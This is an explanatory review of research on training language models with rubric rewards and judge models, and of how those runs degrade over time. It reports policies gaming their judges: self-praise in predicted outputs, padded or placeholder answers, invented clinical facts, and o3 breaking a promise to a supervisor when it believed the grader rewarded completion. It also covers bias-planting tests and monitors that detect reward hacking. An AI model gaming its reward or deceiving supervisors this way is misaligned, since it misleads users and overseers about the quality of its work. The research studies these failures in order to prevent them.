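Baichuan, a Chinese developer, used prompt-specific rubrics to train a medical model with 32 billion parameters. According to *Baichuan-M2* (2025), language models drafted the criteria, and medical experts selected the useful ones and weighted them from −10 to 10. Baichuan expanded these examples into a larger set and trained a rubric generator on it. In a test on 100 cases, the generator's criteria agreed with the experts' 92.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 compared them and counted two criteria as agreeing if they concerned the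 same aspect of an answer, even if they differed in detail.

Criteria with negative weights describe behavior that an answer should avoid. Baichuan found that judges often misread these criteria. The judges tended to decide whether the answer was good or bad, when they had been asked whether it matched the description of bad behavior. Baichuan therefore wrote separate judging instructions for positive and negative criteria. The ambiguous pitfalls in the Rubrics as Rewards study could have caused the same confusion.

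Baichuan ran reinforcement learning in three stages, first on questions with definite answers, then on medical questions with rubrics, and finally on conversations with a simulated patient, where each excerpt had a new rubric. It removed the KL penalty to keep it from limiting how much the reward could increase.

The policy soon began writing answers that covered as much as possible, so Baichuan added a brevity bonus equal to 4/√length. An answer could earn it only if the group's rubric scores were high enough and its own score was outside the bottom fifth. If length is in tokens, an answer of 400 tokens gets a bonus of 0.2 and one of 1,600 gets 0.1, compared with a maximum of 1 from the rubric. Going from 400 to 1,600 tokens to meet one more criterion would then lower the total reward if that criterion made up less than a tenth of the rubric.

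The published results looked good. The policy's score on a random subset of HealthBench rose during training while its answers became shorter. Medical experts also compared the finished model, Baichuan-M2, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on 57 complex cases from Chinese hospitals. Baichuan-M2's advantage was widest in communication, where the experts preferred it in 67% of evaluations, and narrowest in safety, where they preferred it in 34%.

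Five months later, *Baichuan-M3* (2026), the report on the next model, described this method as "highly susceptible" to reward hacking and reported wordy answers, defensive templates and invented details. Once the policy met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical facts that might earn the remaining points, and some of them were false. Baichuan attributed the problem to rubrics based only on the question, which stay the same however the policy's answers change. The problem had not been visible in M2's rising HealthBench curve.

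For M3, Baichuan kept a core rubric for each question and added criteria based on the policy's own answers. A language model searches high-scoring answers for hidden defects and drafts new criteria, which human experts review. Baichuan applies a new criterion only if the policy violates it often, and retires it once violations have nearly stopped. This addresses the difficulty that Gunjal and colleagues had with pitfalls, because the rubric writer can now see the mistakes. But retiring a criterion removes the pressure to meet it, so the policy could start violating it again. Baichuan's report includes no experiment that tests these changing rubrics on their own.

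Baichuan did test its other main change, a reward for factual accuracy. A small model splits each answer into separate claims, and a search agent looks for evidence in medical sources. The penalty depends on the share of claims that are false or uncertain, with more weight on those central to the answer. Baichuan trained three policies from the same checkpoint and plotted their HealthBench scores and hallucination rates during training:

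| Reward | HealthBench | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | Highest, about 0.68 | Rose to about 0.08 |
| Rubric and a fixed penalty | Fell sharply | Fell |
| Rubric and an adjustable penalty | About 0.665 | Fell to about 0.035 |

The first policy is the most useful evidence on long training in these reports. It scored best on HealthBench while its claims became less reliable. Its reward used neither the HealthBench criteria nor the fact checks, so both were independent measures. Physicians had written the HealthBench criteria, but someone tracking only that score would still have concluded that training was going well.

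The adjustable penalty depends on the rubric score. The total reward is

R = R_rubric + λ × R_fact

where R_fact runs from 0, for an answer whose claims all have support, down to −1. The multiplier λ is close to 0 at a rubric score of 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85 and close to 1 at 0.95. Baichuan chose this design so that the policy could learn medical reasoning before the penalty applied in full.

At high error rates, the formula has the side effect of rewarding the policy for meeting fewer criteria. If 10% of an answer's claims, by weight, lack support, raising its rubric score from 0.75 to 0.95 increases the total from about 0.75 to 0.85. If 30% lack support, the same improvement reduces the total to about 0.65. The penalty works as intended only if the policy is already fairly accurate or can correct its claims as it adds detail.

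Baichuan saw a similar problem in conversations with simulated patients. When it rewarded only the overall rubric score, that score rose steadily, but the policy asked more redundant questions. Penalizing the whole conversation reduced the repetition but made the questioning much less logical, as rated by GPT-5. Penalizing only the exchange that contained the repeated question avoided most of this decline.

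The final M3 combines several specialist policies through distillation, as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 do. It scored 65.1 on HealthBench with a hallucination rate of 3.5%. The version without the factual reward scored 66.2, but its hallucination rate was about 6.5%.

### Self-praise in Qwen-AgentWorld

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports reward hacking in a task that leaves a policy much less room to add persuasive text than medical answers do. The model predicts how software will respond to an action, such as the error message that follows a command. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five fixed dimensions, and the reward is five times the average. Some tasks also have a program that checks whether the prediction is correct and gives either 0 or 25. The developers call the program's reward "rule-based" and combine the judge's rubric reward with it at a ratio of nine to one.

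The policy learned to add self-praise to the predicted output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the judge's score without making the prediction more accurate. It also repeated terms from the judge's instructions. The developers used the program checks as an anchor because praise can't change their result. They also removed the policy's reasoning before the judge saw the prediction, which keeps praise in the reasoning from reaching the judge but doesn't remove praise in the prediction itself.

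The developers tried replacing the rubric with two other rewards. In the first, a judge compared the new prediction with one from the starting policy and picked the one closer to the real output. Training was slow because the judge's choices became erratic when both predictions were plausible. In the second, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real system, and the policy barely improved. Training was steadier with the rubric and program checks combined.

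The rubric score for factuality improved by 11.3% over the run, the most of any dimension, but it remained the lowest of the five. These scores use the same dimensions as the reward, so they can't be used to find a flaw in the rubric.

### Mixed rewards and longer runs

Other developers combine several kinds of reward. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a mix of program checks, generative reward models, and reward models that score outcomes. The policy also learns from human-written answers, because training only on model-written text tended to produce wordy, formulaic prose. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model that compares pairs of answers, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same approach with a bonus for concise answers of sufficient quality.

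*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the online retailer Shopee, limits how much reward the policy can get from its judge. A frozen judge writes its own criteria and compares the policy's answer with a reference answer where one exists. The reward is 1 if the policy's answer is at least as good as the reference and 0 otherwise, so once the policy reliably matches the reference, it can't increase its reward further.

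In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained four open models for about 800 steps each, more than twice as long as the Scale AI run. GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each of 13,000 prompts, and a judge marked every criterion as met, partly met or not met. The reward also included a score for overall quality and, where possible, programmatic checks of requirements such as length. The models' average scores across five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. The researchers gradually reduced the weight of the overall-quality score, so the rubric had more influence late in the run, when the policy had been trained on it the longest.

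A shorter run shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small policy for 50 steps, or five epochs. The policy's average rubric score in training rose from 0.774 in the first epoch to 0.825 in the third, then declined. The researchers reported results from step 25, the best of ten checkpoints on a validation set. The decline doesn't fit Gao and colleagues' definition of overoptimization, because the rubric score that fell was the proxy. A second judge also favored the step-25 policy over the starting model, but the researchers considered that check inconclusive because they had changed both the answers and the judge.

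The table compares the two longer research runs, by Gunjal and colleagues and by Weng and colleagues, with the three released models whose reports describe online training on rubric rewards in detail.

| Model or study | Rubric source | Judge | Run length | Anchors | Quality curve during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | GPT-4o or o3-mini, from reference answers | GPT-4o-mini | 300 steps | None described; KL coefficient undisclosed | None |
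| Weng and colleagues | GPT-5, from the prompt | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | About 800 steps | Program checks and an overall-quality score | Main results cover finished policies |
| *Baichuan-M2* | Trained generator, from expert examples | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Earlier training on definite answers; brevity bonus; no KL penalty | Subset of HealthBench |
| *Baichuan-M3* | Core criteria from the question; others from the policy's answers | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Fact checks; distillation from specialists | HealthBench and hallucination rate |
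| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Five fixed dimensions | Unnamed language model | Pool of 92,308 training examples; no step count with the recipe | Program checks | Training rubric's dimensions only |

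## What happens when training against a fixed rubric and judge continues

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups trained policies against fixed rubrics and judges and measured quality during training with a second judge. Their models are much smaller than commercial ones, but these experiments come closest to repeating Gao and colleagues' test with rubrics in place of a learned reward model.

### A weak judge and a strong judge with the same rubrics

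Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for five epochs using GRPO. They trained it separately on medical and science questions, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in one run and a strong one (OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B) in another for each subject. Every question had its own rubric. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), used only for evaluation, scored the answers on the same rubrics. Comparing the panel's scores with the training judge's can therefore reveal criteria that the judge misapplied, but not criteria missing from the rubrics.

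The researchers first compared each judge with the panel on answers from the untrained model. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. Most of its errors were undeserved credit, which it gave on 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria in both subjects and gave undeserved credit on about 5%.

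Those figures describe the judges before the policy had adapted to them. To track the effect of training, the researchers calculated an exploitation rate every 25 steps. They took the criteria that the training judge credited at the current checkpoint but not at the previous one, and calculated the share, by rubric weight, that all three panel members rejected.

Suppose that between steps 100 and 125 an answer gains credit for three more criteria, with weights 5, 3 and 2. All three panel members reject the criterion with weight 3. Only two reject the one with weight 2, so it doesn't count as exploited. The exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. This is a cautious estimate because it counts only unanimous rejections.

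With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. According to the panel, most of the new credit the policy was gaining by the end was undeserved. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The rate of undeserved credits among new credits can rise because real improvements become rarer, even if the policy isn't finding new tricks any faster. Suppose an early 25-step window has 60 real improvements and 40 undeserved credits, and a later one has 20 real improvements and 40 undeserved credits. The rate rises from 40% to 67%, although the judge makes no more mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues describe later training as producing more of the same errors, so undeserved credits may have increased while real improvements fell. Finding out whether the answers got worse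 requires a score that doesn't depend on new credits.

HealthBench provides a separate test for the medical runs. GPT-4.1 scored each checkpoint's answers to the same 1,000 prompts against physician-written criteria that were not used in training.

| Step | HealthBench, strong judge | HealthBench, weak judge | Panel's score, weak judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.246 |
| 100 | 0.266 | 0.255 | 0.332 |
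| 200 | 0.303 | 0.293 | 0.365 |
| 300 | 0.317 | 0.282 | 0.369 |
| 350 | 0.319 | 0.285 | 0.379 |
| 450 | 0.316 | 0.277 | 0.360 |

When trained with the weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the policy lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from their published scores is 19%. They also describe the strong-judge policy as improving through the final checkpoint, although its score levels off after step 350.

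The decline was modest, and at step 450 the weak-judge policy still scored well above the untrained model. In science, its panel score rose from 0.302 to 0.357 by step 250, then stayed nearly flat, at 0.353 by step 450.

All four runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, ten times the value in DeepSeek-R1. In this setting, the penalty didn't stop the policy from exploiting the weak judge.

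### What the judges got wrong

The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge counted a criterion as met and the whole panel said it was not. GPT-5.4 read the explanations from both sides and described why each mistake happened. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions, and nearly all the mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here are invented.

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion asks the answer to advise against ibuprofen and explain the risk to the kidneys. The answer gives only the advice, and the judge marks the criterion as met.
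- **Credit for something unstated (34.6%).** The criterion asks for a statement that a rash isn't contagious. The answer says only that the child can go to school, and the judge infers the rest.
- **Credit for a loose match (29.4%).** The criterion asks for a particular fact about blood volume in pregnancy. The answer discusses blood changes in pregnancy without stating that fact.

The judges made the most common of these mistakes despite instructions to mark a criterion as unmet if any part of it was missing. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training.

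All three kinds give credit to answers that are only close to correct. A policy can earn that credit by mentioning many relevant topics without getting any of them exactly right, and it doesn't need an odd trigger word or flattery to do so. The problem is hard to see by reading a few answers because each one looks like a reasonable attempt.

### A warning sign that needs no second judge

Running a panel of leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy and the rubrics.

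At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric in view and without it. The gap is the average, over all the answers, of

(log-probability per token without the rubric) − (log-probability per token with the rubric)

The gap is normally negative, because the rubric makes these answers more likely. Suppose that early in training the averages are −1.4 without the rubric and −0.9 with it. The gap is −0.5, so each token is on average about 1.65 times as probable with the rubric in context. If the averages later become −1.2 and −1.0, the gap shrinks to −0.2 and the ratio falls to 1.22. The policy now produces more of what the rubric rewards even when the rubric is not in context.

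In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score was highest at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so with the weak judge it never indicated that training should stop. In the medical runs with the weak judge, which included two larger policies, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 points out of 100 below its peak. Relying on the training judge would have left it 0.45 to 1.81 points below.

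Longer answers don't seem to explain the result. Answers grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing.

In the check on this method, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 on medical questions when the rubric was in its instructions. Five epochs of training against the weak judge never raised the model's score above 0.38 without the rubric. The model could already satisfy most of the criteria when given them, so the low scores came mainly from not being told what to include.

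This signal measures how much of the rubric the policy has absorbed, so it can't detect problems the rubric omits. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until training ended, even though judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers.

### Six hundred steps without a safeguard

A second Scale AI team, Yang and colleagues, found a much steeper decline. They trained policies with fixed rubrics for 600 steps as a comparison for a method that changes the rubric during training. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge. Every 20 steps, it and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. The medical questions came from HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, and the science questions were 368 from the ResearchQA benchmark that the policy had not seen in training.

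With Qwen3-8B as the policy, both judges' medical scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200, then fell 21.5 points to about 46% by step 600.

Smaller policies followed the same pattern:

| Policy | Medical peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
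|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

Each row comes from one medical run and one science run, and the medical declines are less certain than they look. The peak is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements, so some fall after it would be likely even if quality had stayed level. Repeated runs can also differ a lot. When Yang and colleagues trained the 4B medical policy twice with their proposed fix and the same settings, the late scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, a difference as large as the 8B policy's whole medical decline. The science declines of 16 to 22 points are too large for these effects to explain, and scores fell in all six runs.

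At step 600, the researchers compared the two judges on every criterion that described something desirable. For 43.4% of these criteria in science, GPT-4o-mini gave credit and the stronger judge did not. The reverse happened for only 0.1%. In medicine, the figures were 41.5% and 2.5%. The disagreements were mostly in one direction, whereas random disagreement would produce errors in both.

Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure but add little content. In science, every late answer ran into the length limit, so the stronger judge was grading incomplete answers, and the measured fall might have been smaller with a higher limit. Still, any user would notice that the policy could no longer finish an answer, and GPT-4o-mini's score didn't reflect this decline.

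### When the training reward is nearly at its maximum

During steps 400 to 600, the 8B policy's average reward on its training prompts was 98.0% in medicine and 94.8% in science. A developer who saw only those numbers might conclude that the policy had almost mastered both subjects.

When rewards are this high, they differ little between answers, and GRPO magnifies those small differences. The medical rubrics had about 30 criteria on average. If the criteria had equal weights, a reward of 98% would mean answers missed fewer than one criterion on average.

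Suppose 15 of the policy's 16 answers to a prompt meet all 30 criteria and get a reward of 1, while the other misses one criterion and gets 0.967. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the 15 answers have an advantage of about 0.26 each and the other has an advantage of −3.87, so the verdict on one criterion determines the entire update for that prompt.

If the verdict is right, this correction is useful. But if all 16 answers miss the criterion and the judge fails only one of them, training strongly penalizes the one answer that the judge graded correctly.

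Saturation may explain why the decline continued, but the published averages don't show whether it started the decline, because they begin at step 400, well after both peaks. The explanation also depends on dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, as in DeepSeek-V3.2, the answer with the missing criterion would have an advantage of only about −0.03.

### Comparing the length of different runs

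The original Rubrics as Rewards study also used GPT-4o-mini as its main judge, and it trained for 300 steps. Both later studies found peaks at 200 to 240 steps, but a step can involve very different amounts of training, so these peaks don't show that the original run was too long.

Mahmoud and colleagues report in their appendix a batch size of 8 on each of 16 GPUs, or 128 prompts per step. At that rate, five passes through 12,519 medical prompts would take about 489 steps, which is consistent with their last checkpoint at step 475. Yang and colleagues don't state a batch size. Their 600 steps covered the 29,418 science prompts about 1.3 times, which implies about 64 prompts per step. The original study's batch of 96 could mean 96 prompts, or only six if it counts answers.

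| Run | Prompts per step | Step of the peak | Prompts used by the peak | Prompts in the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | 96 or 6 | No curve | Unknown | 28,800 or 1,800 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medical, weak judge | 128 | 200 (HealthBench) | 25,600 | About 61,000 |
| Yang and colleagues, science, 8B | About 64 | About 200 | About 12,800 | About 38,000 |

If the original batch was 96 prompts, that run processed as many prompts as 225 of Mahmoud and colleagues' steps, so it ended close to where their HealthBench score peaked. If it was 96 answers, the run was equivalent to only 14 of their steps and ended long before any peak. This comparison is rough because the learning rate also determines how far each step moves the policy, and Mahmoud and colleagues' rate was about four times Yang and colleagues'.

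The original study's reported gains fit either reading, because a policy trained somewhat past its peak can still beat the untrained model, as happened in the weak-judge medical run.

Quality can decline before the policy sees any rubric twice, so training for only one epoch is not enough to prevent the decline. In Yang and colleagues' science run, quality peaked less than halfway through the first epoch. The policy had not yet seen most of the training questions, so it can't have been memorizing their rubrics. It was probably learning habits that earn credit on many rubrics.

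### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which of a judge's weaknesses a policy will find. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* therefore adds a known weakness to the judge. Its test environment, CHERRL, uses two copies of the same model, Qwen3.5-27B. One scores the answer against the rubric from 0 to 1. The other adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds a planted feature in the answer. The score without the bonus serves as the reference.

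The researchers tried four features: particular words or phrases, a warm closing tone, self-praise, and a rigid format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each one on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct. They counted reward hacking as starting at the step when the bonus was noticeably raising the average reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers.

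| Training data | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Start of hacking | Benchmark score | Score without a planted feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 |
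| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

The benchmark is HealthBench for the policies trained on it and IFBench, a test of following instructions, for those trained on VerInstruct. Before training, the policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench. Scores fell below these levels for the HealthBench policy trained with a bonus for self-praise and for every policy trained with a feature planted in VerInstruct. The other two HealthBench policies improved slightly, but by much less than the policy trained without a bonus.

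In the two remaining settings, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, the policy didn't learn to use the feature during the run. The researchers suspect the feature was too rare in those answers for the policy to learn it.

The odds ratio helps explain the timing. It compares how common a feature is in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. If 10% of good answers and 20% of bad ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.11 and 0.25, and the ratio is 0.44. Ordinary training then discourages the habit because it tends to appear in answers that score badly. When the ratio is close to 1, the habit is about as common in good answers as in bad ones, so training doesn't discourage it. Within each dataset, the habit started later in runs with a lower ratio. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the mechanism is plausible.

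In three of the six cases, hacking began after step 300, so a run that stopped at that step would have shown no hacking even though the judge had the same flaws. Self-praise took the longest to appear on both datasets and did the most damage.

Once hacking began, the planted habit became at least 40 percentage points more common over the next 100 steps in every case except the rigid format, which is harder for a model this small to produce. A smaller bonus delayed hacking but didn't prevent it. When the bonus was for particular words on HealthBench, hacking began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, step 91 with 0.5, and step 133 with 0.3.

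These bonuses are large compared with most biases in a real judge, and each run had only one. A real judge's many small biases could take much longer to matter, or could combine in ways this test doesn't cover. To check the reference score, two of the researchers graded answers from 24 points in training. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095, which is close enough to see the larger changes.

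General benchmarks showed the self-praise problem less clearly. On Arena-Hard, the VerInstruct policy with the self-praise habit scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. The researchers suggest that the benchmark's judge may give higher scores to some of the same habits.

They also built an agent that reads the training logs and tries to date the start of hacking without seeing the two parts of the reward. Its best version missed the dates in the table by a total of 120 steps across the six runs and cost about five cents per run. Simpler monitors that read samples of the policy's reasoning detected nothing in three of the six. But all six runs contained a planted trick, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

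### Using a frozen copy of the policy as the judge

A developer training its best model may have no stronger judge available. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) studied this situation at Meta in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, to write research plans. A copy of the starting model graded each plan and, unlike Kimi K2's critic, stayed fixed throughout training.

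Another language model extracted the rubrics from published papers, with ten criteria for each research goal. The judge also saw a reference solution that was hidden from the policy. For each criterion, the judge had to list any general faults in the relevant part of the plan, such as vagueness or needless cost. A criterion counted as met only if the list was empty. To discourage padding, the researchers penalized plans longer than 750 words.

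The frozen judge's score kept rising, but after about step 120 the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped rising with it. The researchers call this overoptimization. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have raised the frozen judge's score. The two judges' ratings diverged most clearly on efficiency in cost and effort, where the frozen judge's rose and Claude's fell.

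To avoid overoptimization, the researchers chose the checkpoint at step 100 for their main tests. They then asked 25 machine learning experts to compare its plans with the untrained model's on 100 research goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons, but the trained model won only 36.4% on feasibility and 43.7% on clarity. So even at this checkpoint, the experts saw the weakness that Claude had detected during training.

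This is some of the best evidence from human experts that rubric training can improve open-ended work. But it comes from a short run, and the researchers used an outside judge to help decide when to stop. The experts didn't evaluate any later checkpoint.

Goel and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. In a smaller experiment with a 4-billion-parameter policy, Claude judged 29.7% of criteria met after 200 steps without the penalty and 23.3% with it. This fits Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that a KL penalty works much like early stopping, since a policy slowed by the penalty would score lower after the same number of steps. The experiment compared the policies at only one training length, so it can't show which would hold up better in a longer run.

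*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, suggests that long training can also make a model's behavior depend more on what it has learned about its grader. The researchers took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures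 were 40% and 24%. The o3 training was not specific to rubrics, so this isn't evidence that rubric rewards fail. But a model that relies on what it has learned about its grader might exploit a judge's weakness without first discovering it by chance.

### Would larger policies or better judges avoid the problem?

To test whether a more capable policy would improve its answers instead of exploiting the judge, Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies scored higher with the panel, but for all three sizes, the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Yang and colleagues' policies, which ranged from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, also showed no sign that size protects against a decline. Commercial policies are far larger, and these results don't show what a model with a trillion parameters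 would do, but they give no reason to expect the problem to disappear with size.

Better judges help. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the exploitation rate stayed low and HealthBench scores didn't fall noticeably. Someone could reasonably argue that these experiments mostly show the danger of using GPT-4o-mini as a judge, since it is an old, cheap model that no leading developer would rely on today.

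That argument has some force, but the strong judge had an easy task, because the 7-billion-parameter policy it graded was a much smaller model. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't use it to train their 14- or 32-billion-parameter policies, so we don't know how much of the benefit depends on the judge being far more capable than the policy. A developer training its most capable model can't have that advantage. Goel and colleagues' experiment is closer to that situation, and there the scores diverged after about 120 steps. Their judge may have been unusually poor, though. Of all the judges Mahmoud and colleagues considered, a model with the same name agreed least with the panel, at 61.9% in medicine. Goel and colleagues did try to make their judge stricter by having it list a plan's weaknesses first.

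Cost also gives developers a reason to use weaker judges. With 128 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt, the medical run required nearly a million gradings. Yang and colleagues used their stronger judge only for evaluation because it costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

The strong-judge runs may also have been too short to show a decline. HealthBench scores leveled off after step 350, and the last measurement was at step 450. In CHERRL, some habits took longer than that to appear.

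Another objection is that language models supplied most of the reference scores. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, but answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps against a judge may be harder to grade. GPT-OSS-120B also matched the experts about as well as the panel members did on the expert-labeled answers. The panel may therefore have been wrong to reject some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that it rejected in the strong-judge runs.

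This matters less for the weak-judge results, where the panel's score and HealthBench both began to fall, though a language model applied the criteria in both cases. In Goel and colleagues' study, a jury of three leading models agreed with the experts' preferences better than chance but not closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Judges this noisy can detect an average difference over many answers, but they could also share a bias that grows as the policy's style changes. None of these studies ran the most direct check, which would be to have experts blindly compare answers from the best and last checkpoints.

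## When answers satisfy the rubric and get worse

A better judge can stop a policy from earning credit for criteria it hasn't met, but it can't help when an answer meets every criterion and is still bad because the rubric omits something important. For example, Moonshot AI warns that Kimi K2's rubrics may favor overconfident answers. Experiments from 2026 suggest a more general problem. Rubrics mostly list things to include, so a policy can keep raising its score by adding material that readers don't need.

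### How a worse answer gets full marks

Suppose a patient writes, "I stepped on a rusty nail this morning. My last tetanus shot was seven years ago. Do I need another?" A good answer needs only two sentences. It would recommend a booster, because the wound is dirty and the last shot was more than five years ago, and it would tell the patient to wash the wound. An invented rubric for this question has six criteria:

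| Criterion (invented) | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a booster | 5 | Met | Met |
| Advises washing the wound | 2 | Met | Met |
| Warns that the answer can't replace a doctor | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Names the bacterium that causes tetanus | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Lists other injuries that can lead to tetanus | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Explains how the vaccine works | 1 | Not met | Met |
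| Score | | 7/12 | 12/12 |

The long answer gives the same advice, then adds the stock warning, the name of the bacterium, and a list of burns, bites and other injuries. It ends with "The vaccine trains your immune system to block the tetanus toxin, and it also keeps the wound from getting infected." The first half of that sentence earns a point, but the second half is false, and a patient who believes it may ignore redness and pus. No criterion covers the false claim, so even a judge that makes no mistakes must give the answer full marks.

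Real rubrics often miss such errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, and had another model insert a single clinical error into each. They scored both versions with the benchmark's own criteria, and the most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, the rubrics scored 0.599 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means the original always scores higher. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, checked 117 of the HealthBench pairs. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or care. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics missed most often, since nobody can list every possible wrong number in advance.

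### Judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical policy they had trained with their strong judge. They used the three leading models from their reference panel as judges to compare the policy's final answers to 500 prompts with the untrained model's. These judges preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when shown the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when the rubric was withheld.

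The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one roughly halved the fall in overall quality in medicine and cut it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. Even in science, the policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons against the untrained model when the evaluators had no rubric.

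In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal with a different training judge. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same medical prompts, and its answers then won only 10.6% of comparisons with the untrained model's, and 22.1% on HealthBench. When they changed the reward so that it also depended on the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct, the win rates rose to 68.0% and 74.1%. Changing the reward reversed the preference, which is good evidence that the missing penalties matter. But GPT-5.4 made these comparisons using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, which stress accuracy and conciseness, so the new reward trained the policy on much of what the comparisons measured.

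### Mostly things to include

To see why the policy's answers changed in this way, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 of their rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and the model couldn't classify the rest. The table shows how often answers satisfied each kind before and after training with the strong judge:

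| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety warning | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All things to include** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
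| Avoids specified bad content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
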